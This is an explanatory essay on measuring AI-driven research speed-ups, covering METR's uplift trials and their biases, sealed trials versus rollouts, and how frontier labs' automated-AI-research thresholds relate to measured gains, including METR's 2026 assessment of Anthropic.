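Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before the coin tosses so that developers couldn't raise the count by splitting work into smaller pieces when they used AI. The amount of work could still vary, because a developer can do a task more or less thoroughly. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on tasks where they could use AI.

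The METR study in which many developers avoided working without AI was a follow-up to this one. It covered over 800 tasks, and ten of its 57 developers had taken part in the original. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time a task took when AI was allowed:

| Developers | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
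| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR did not trust the newer figures because of the missing developers and tasks. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. With AI, six would take three hours each and the other four would take one hour each. AI would cut the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI speeds up less, the trial will show a saving of 25%, even with careful randomization.

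### Spillover inside one person's week

Randomizing tasks also requires assuming no interference between one developer's tasks. The time a task takes without AI must not depend on whether the developer used AI for other tasks, but it often will.

If AI explains an unfamiliar part of the program to a developer during Monday's task, the developer will work faster there on Tuesday without AI. Code that AI wrote on Monday also stays in the project. Both effects shorten the tasks done without AI, so the trial understates AI's benefit, just as shared code narrows the gap between treated and control teams.

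Regular use of AI could have the opposite effect if people get worse at working alone. *Cyborg evals*, a LessWrong post, argues that engineers who now depend on AI make a biased baseline. In its example, a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 now takes them 20 without AI. A trial that used 20 hours as its baseline would overstate how much AI has sped up work since 2024, although it would correctly measure what those engineers would lose if they had to stop using AI.

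Waiting for an AI agent also makes task time hard to measure. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes instructing an agent, waits an hour for it and spends 20 minutes checking the result, while a similar task without AI takes 90 minutes. The task with AI looks slower if the trial counts all 100 minutes, but more than twice as fast if it counts only the developer's 40 active minutes. If the developer spends the hour on a task without AI, switching between the two may slow that second task, and the trial would count the delay as part of the time needed to work without AI. METR found that some developers filled the wait with unrelated work and had trouble reporting their time.

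Developers can also shift work from one condition to the other. If a task without AI needs tedious tests, the developer might skip them and add them during a later task that allows AI. The first task then looks quicker than it should, and the second looks slower. Some participants in the follow-up reported that documentation, tests or code quality differed between the conditions. In the original study, developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin tosses, so they could have done the tasks without AI while they were fresh, or left them until they were tired. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether this affected the result.

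A lab can avoid most of these problems by keeping each person in one condition for the whole trial. But METR notes that this would increase refusals, because some participants would have to do every task without AI. It would also make the estimates less precise, because differences between people would again add noise to the comparison. METR considered paying more for shorter, more intense trials, and returning to fixed tasks.

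### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

In the pilot that METR published in November 2026, every participant worked with an AI model, either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, who ran the pilot, had all participants work on the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training for a particular purpose. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to make the script as fast as those with Opus 4.6 made it in eight, a speed-up of 1.8.

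This measure avoids several of the problems in the earlier studies. Participants could not choose a task that suited their model, and everyone's work was scored on the same objective metric, running time. Because the limit applied to active human time, participants did not have to decide how to count an hour spent waiting for an agent. The measure may still favour a model that can work alone for longer, since that saves human hours even if the result arrives no sooner.

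The 1.8 is a ratio of the times needed to reach the same result, and the final results could differ by much more or much less. Suppose a script takes 60 minutes to run, and people with the older model get it down to 20 minutes after eight hours of work. People with the newer model reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, but by then they have found the easy savings, and after eight hours they have only got it down to 18 minutes. They reached 20 minutes 1.8 times as fast, but their final script takes only 10% less time to run than the other group's.

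The figure also comes from only one task. A model that is unusually good at speeding up code may help much less with choosing or interpreting experiments, and eight hours is too short to show whether people who rely on it understand their code a month later. Results could also differ with other participants. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, another LessWrong post, reanalyzes METR's early-2025 result. It estimates that if effects varied between populations as much as they do in medical and economic trials, repeat studies could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more.

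### The benefits and costs outside the trial

The pilot's task was the kind of work that causes spillover in a real lab. If a researcher makes a shared fine-tuning script twice as fast, every team that uses the script benefits. A sealed trial measures how much sooner the researcher finishes, but leaves out the time the other teams save.

A well-run sealed trial would find these results in some of the earlier examples if it could measure experiments per month and give each participant enough chips. The rollout gap is the difference between treated and control teams when half the lab has the agent.

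| Lab | Sealed trial | Rollout gap | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents improve shared code | 12 | 10 | 50 |
| Helpful spillover | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Harmful spillover | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Treated teams get in one another's way, control teams benefit | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The sealed trial measures the effect of giving the agent to one team alone, regardless of spillover. In the last lab, it detects a benefit that the half-finished rollout misses completely. But its estimate is 20 in labs whose total effects are 50, 10 and 4. Unlike the rollout gap, it isn't a lower bound on the total effect when control teams gain from spillover but treated teams lose.

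The result also depends on how many chips the lab reserves. In the first queue example, treated teams submitted 30% more jobs. With plenty of reserved chips, they would finish all of them, even though the real cluster had room for only 25% more. With a tight quota, they would finish no more jobs than before, and the trial would show only whether they chose better jobs. The most useful reserve would probably give each person as many chips as they would have after a full rollout, but the lab would need to predict that number.

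The lab could recover some of the missing benefit by randomizing the version of the code as well as the model. Suppose it waits until every team has used the agent for several months, then gives half the participants February's code and half the current code. In experiments a week, it might find:

| Code | Old model | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| February's | 10 | 13 |
| Current | 12 | 16 |

When everybody uses February's code, the new agent produces 3 more experiments than the old model. With the current code, the new agent produces 6 more than the old model with February's code. Some of the extra 3 is spillover through shared code, but the lab should not credit the new agent with all of it, because people and the old model will also have improved the code since February. This comparison would still miss the effects of ideas and congestion, which a comparison of a whole lab with its own past,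 such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, would include.

### Repeating the trial with each new model

The best argument for sealed trials is that a lab can repeat them, whereas a rollout happens only once, under conditions that won't recur. The lab can keep the task the same for every new model and see whether the speed-up is growing.

A sealed trial can also include an old model for as long as that model still runs. Comparing the newest model directly with the one from before the first rollout would show the gradual increase that studying each rollout separately would miss.

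*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong post, proposes rerunning a fixed set of tasks whenever a new model comes out. Fifty tasks that take a person with AI about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. METR (2026) notes that most of the costs of a $1.9 million biology trial were fixed, so adding another model would have been straightforward once the researchers had recruited the participants.

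The task will eventually stop being useful. People who have done it once will be faster the second time, so each round needs new participants. Solutions may leak into the data used to train later models. The work also changes, because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. METR distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the increase in the value of the work, and shows that they can differ substantially.

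Suppose a researcher spends 32 hours a week designing experiments and 8 hours making charts, and AI makes charts eight times as fast. The old week's work would now take 33 hours, a speed-up of 1.2. But the researcher then makes many more charts, spending 30 hours on design and 10 on charts. Without AI, the new week's work would take 110 hours, a speed-up of 2.75. If most of the extra charts are barely worth having, the value of the work has risen by much less than 2.75 times. A trial that keeps the old tasks will leave out the extra charts, but switching to the new tasks may overstate their value.

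### From one task to a researcher's whole job

The results of a sealed trial can also go into a model of the rest of a researcher's work. In July 2026, METR (2026) used one that divides the work into coding and everything else. If coding took a share $\beta$ of the researcher's time before the new tool and is now $g$ times as fast, the researcher's overall speed-up is

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

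The elasticity $\sigma$ describes how easily extra code can replace other work. At $\sigma = 0$, extra code can't replace any other work, so the two have to grow together. The formula then becomes the earlier one for speeding up a single step of a project. The formula also assumes that researchers divide their time in the best way before and after they get the tool.

If coding takes half the time, the overall speed-up is:

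| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Coding 1.8 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 5.50 |

The elasticity hardly matters for a speed-up like the one in METR's pilot, but it matters a great deal if coding becomes ten times as fast, and it can't be estimated from a trial with a single coding task. As AI improves, the answer will therefore depend more on the model's assumptions and less on the trial.

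A lab could then put the researcher's speed-up into the earlier formula, in which progress depends on labor to the power 0.55. With $\sigma = 1$ and no extra compute, the 1.8-fold speed-up on one task speeds up the researcher 1.34-fold and the lab's progress 1.17-fold. The calculation accounts for limited compute, but it has no term for an agent that improves everyone's code.

To estimate how much more treated teams gain from spillover than control teams do, the lab could combine the sealed trial with its rollout, provided it measures output the same way in both. Suppose the sealed trial gives an own effect of 20, and the gap between treated and control teams is 27.5 when half the lab has the agent. The extra 7.5 must come from the difference in spillover. After a full rollout, that difference would double to 15. But the lab still wouldn't know whether spillover adds 30 to a treated team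 and 15 to a control team, or adds 10 to a treated team and takes 5 from a control team. The total effect would be 50 in the first case and 30 in the second.

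## From a gap between teams to a lab-wide acceleration threshold

Even a well-designed rollout only estimates how much a new agent changes what research teams produce. Safety frameworks mostly set their thresholds in other units, and converting the estimate into those units requires several more assumptions.

### What the thresholds count

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways of reaching its threshold for automated AI research. The first is that models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities improving at twice both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations, in both cases without significant AI contributions. It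 must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even more acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times the compute and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, which together are worth 9 times the compute. A year at the doubled rate would be worth 81 times the compute. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. An earlier version of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic reworded it after readers pointed out that the phrase could mean either.

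The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. One applies to AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the other applies to AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost.

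| Threshold | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacing research staff | What models can do |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | The lab's rate of progress |
| OpenAI, High | A person's productivity, across the whole staff |
| OpenAI, Critical | What a model can do, or the lab's rate of progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A team's work |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The rate of AI progress |

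OpenAI's High level comes closest to what a team comparison measures, although its baseline is 2024 rather than last month's model. The measured gap is only a starting point for assessing the thresholds about a rate of progress.

### From output to progress

| Step | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|
| Measured gap to own effect | A fair lottery or parallel trends, little borrowing, and equal spillover on treated and control teams |
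| Own effect to total effect | A known amount of spillover, or a known direction if a bound is enough |
| One upgrade to all AI help since the baseline | Known effects for the earlier upgrades, which multiply |
| Output to research labor | A measure of output that tracks useful work and that chips don't already limit |
| Labor to better algorithms | A known balance between labor and compute for experiments |
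| Better algorithms to better models | A known contribution from larger training runs |

The AI safety organization Redwood Research gives a useful definition of the labor in the fourth step in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A lab has a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if its AI tools are worth as much to it as having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. A count of finished experiments, by contrast, already depends on how many chips the lab has, so using it in a formula that also accounts for scarce chips would count the shortage twice.

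Cotra (2026) works through the last two steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic. In Anthropic's example, if training compute still triples each year, an 81-fold gain in a year requires algorithms to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, since 27 is $3 \times 3 \times 3$. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, and compute grows no faster than before, the pace of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labor, so tripling that pace takes 9 times the labor.

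With $L$ for the increase in labor, the lab's rate of progress relative to the baseline is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{L}.$$

| Labor | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 2 times |

Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times the labor, a range that reflects uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI. Keeping up the faster pace takes more labor over time, because researchers use up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra's rough guess for the present is 10 times the labor.

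These figures depend heavily on the choice of formula. The earlier formula, in which progress scales with labor to the power 0.55, has no separate term for larger training runs. It implies that four times the labor makes progress 2.1 times as fast, which would cross Anthropic's threshold, while the table above gives only 1.5. A rollout can't show which formula is right, because it measures output and not how much that output improves the next model.

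### A small gap and a doubled rate

Suppose each team completes 100 research tasks a month without the new agent, and the number of tasks is a fair measure of labor. Giving a team access to the agent adds 20 tasks a month to its own output. Once every team has the agent, improvements to shared code and other helpful spillover add another 80 tasks per team, the same proportion as in the earlier shared-code example.

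With half the lab treated, treated teams complete 160 tasks and control teams 140, a gap of 14%. This is much smaller than the effect of the full rollout, after which every team completes 200 tasks, twice as many as before any team was treated.

Doubled output counts as twice the labor, which the formula converts into progress only 1.2 times as fast. If three upgrades in a row follow this pattern, labor grows to 8 times its original level and progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. A lab that multiplied its three measured gaps would instead calculate 1.5 times the labor and progress 1.1 times as fast, so it would report that it was far from the threshold when it had almost reached it.

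When spillover is helpful, the gap between treated and control teams is only a lower bound on the lab's acceleration. It can show that the lab is above an acceleration threshold, but not that the lab is below one, however small the gap is. To rule out even the first doubling of output, the lab would need separate evidence that spillover adds fewer than 80 tasks per team.

### How Anthropic and METR judge it now

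Besides criticizing the sample and framing of the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found the questions too coarse and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It recommended surveying more people, changing the framing and offering finer answer options. It also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI could automate all of it. Given only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

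Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less sure of this than before, and its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the main finding that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though the company did not yet believe it was twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

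METR read a private version that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

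For the assessment it published in November, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

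| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index like this has no natural unit, so whether a ten-point gain is twice as much progress as a five-point gain depends on how the analyst assumes task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption gives the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR explained the 1.4 by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

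METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which shows readers where the gaps are, but they still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

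Within days, Anthropic decided that it had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of November 10 in which the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A rollout could not have settled what to expect from future models, because it measures a model the lab already has.

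Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A lab that pauses general release can still give new models to its own researchers, and the acceleration threshold concerns their work.

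### Before and after, without a control group

Unlike a comparison of teams, estimates like METR's include every kind of spillover, but also the effects of everything else that changed after October 2025. METR therefore had to rule out the other causes one at a time.

It was confident about only one of them, faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli gives much of the credit to compute for experiments, which is separate from training compute. Hiring is another possible cause, and according to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa also says Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more unusual than it was.

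Another possible cause of the acceleration is a change in training methods. After the assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Nobody credited AI agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training method later. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. For AI to account for 80% of the acceleration a year later, its contribution must have grown while that of the other causes shrank. That may well have happened, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence for it.

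A single large jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and one unusually big model adds 10 points at once. The index rises 25 points that year, apparently 1.7 times the old rate, and then returns to rising 15 points a year. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that the unreleased models METR included rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. A jump alone would not meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires a trend that seems likely to lead to more acceleration.

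The missing control group also matters because of how the threshold is worded. Suppose a lab's rate of progress rises from 1 to 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.2, so AI made progress 1.67 times as fast. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at double "the rate we'd expect" as well as double the historical rate. If the expected rate means the rate expected without AI, the lab would need to reach 2.4.

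A rollout could help here, because changes that help all teams equally cancel out of the gap between treated and control teams. Suppose a lab's average output rises by 70 tasks between the month before a rollout and the month after everyone has the agent, and treated teams were 20 tasks ahead at the halfway point. If spillover was helpful and no stronger for control teams than for treated teams, the agent's total effect was at least 20 tasks. If the other changes also raised output, it was at most 70. That range is wide, but finding both ends of it takes both comparisons. A series of rollouts could also show whether each new model helped more than the last, as METR's account of the past year implies.

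Staff estimates are a poor substitute. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October 2026. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the tenfold increase in labor that doubling the rate of progress might require. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the programmers in its own 2025 study misjudged how AI affected their speed.

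### What a lab would need to report

If a lab wanted others to trust a rollout study, the gap and its margin of error would not be enough. It would also have to publish:

- how it chose which teams went first, which teams managers exempted, and who changed teams later
- the share of teams and of staff with the agent in each month, and which model everyone else was using
- how much treated teams' code the control teams ran, and how often they borrowed the agent
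- how many chips each group used, how many jobs it submitted and how long they waited
- the plan it fixed before the lottery

The plan matters most for a result that could trigger burdensome precautions. It should name the measure of output, the baseline month, the main analysis, the formula for turning output into progress, and the result that the lab would treat as a warning. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much an analyst's choices can change the result. A lab that made those choices after seeing the data could probably find a defensible analysis that put the result on either side of two. It could prevent this by giving the plan to an outside reviewer before drawing lots.

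The earlier disputes suggest some other rules. The lab should say how many teams' data are missing, so that readers don't have to wonder whether it counted blanks as zeros. It should publish its estimate and not just whether it passed the threshold, since "not yet by a factor of 2" described a private estimate of almost two. It should also report abandoned rollouts, because publishing only the ones that went smoothly would give readers a biased sample.

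Confidentiality is a weaker excuse for withholding these figures than for withholding training data or benchmark scores of unreleased models, because a lab can give output, waiting times and exposure as percentages of their February levels without describing its training methods. An outside reviewer could check the underlying records in private. Anthropic's policy already includes plans for central logs of all critical AI development activity and for outside review of its risk reports. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only risk category in the report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with no external evaluator.

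Without these details, a reader who sees only the gap between teams can't tell whether it is too high or too low. Suppose treated teams are 14% ahead at each of two labs. At the first, control teams run almost none of the treated teams' code, but their jobs wait twice as long as in February, and the logs show that treated teams' extra jobs caused the delay. The 14% is probably too high there. At the second lab, waiting times have not changed, but control teams spend half their running time in code that treated teams' agents rewrote and made faster, so the 14% is probably too low.
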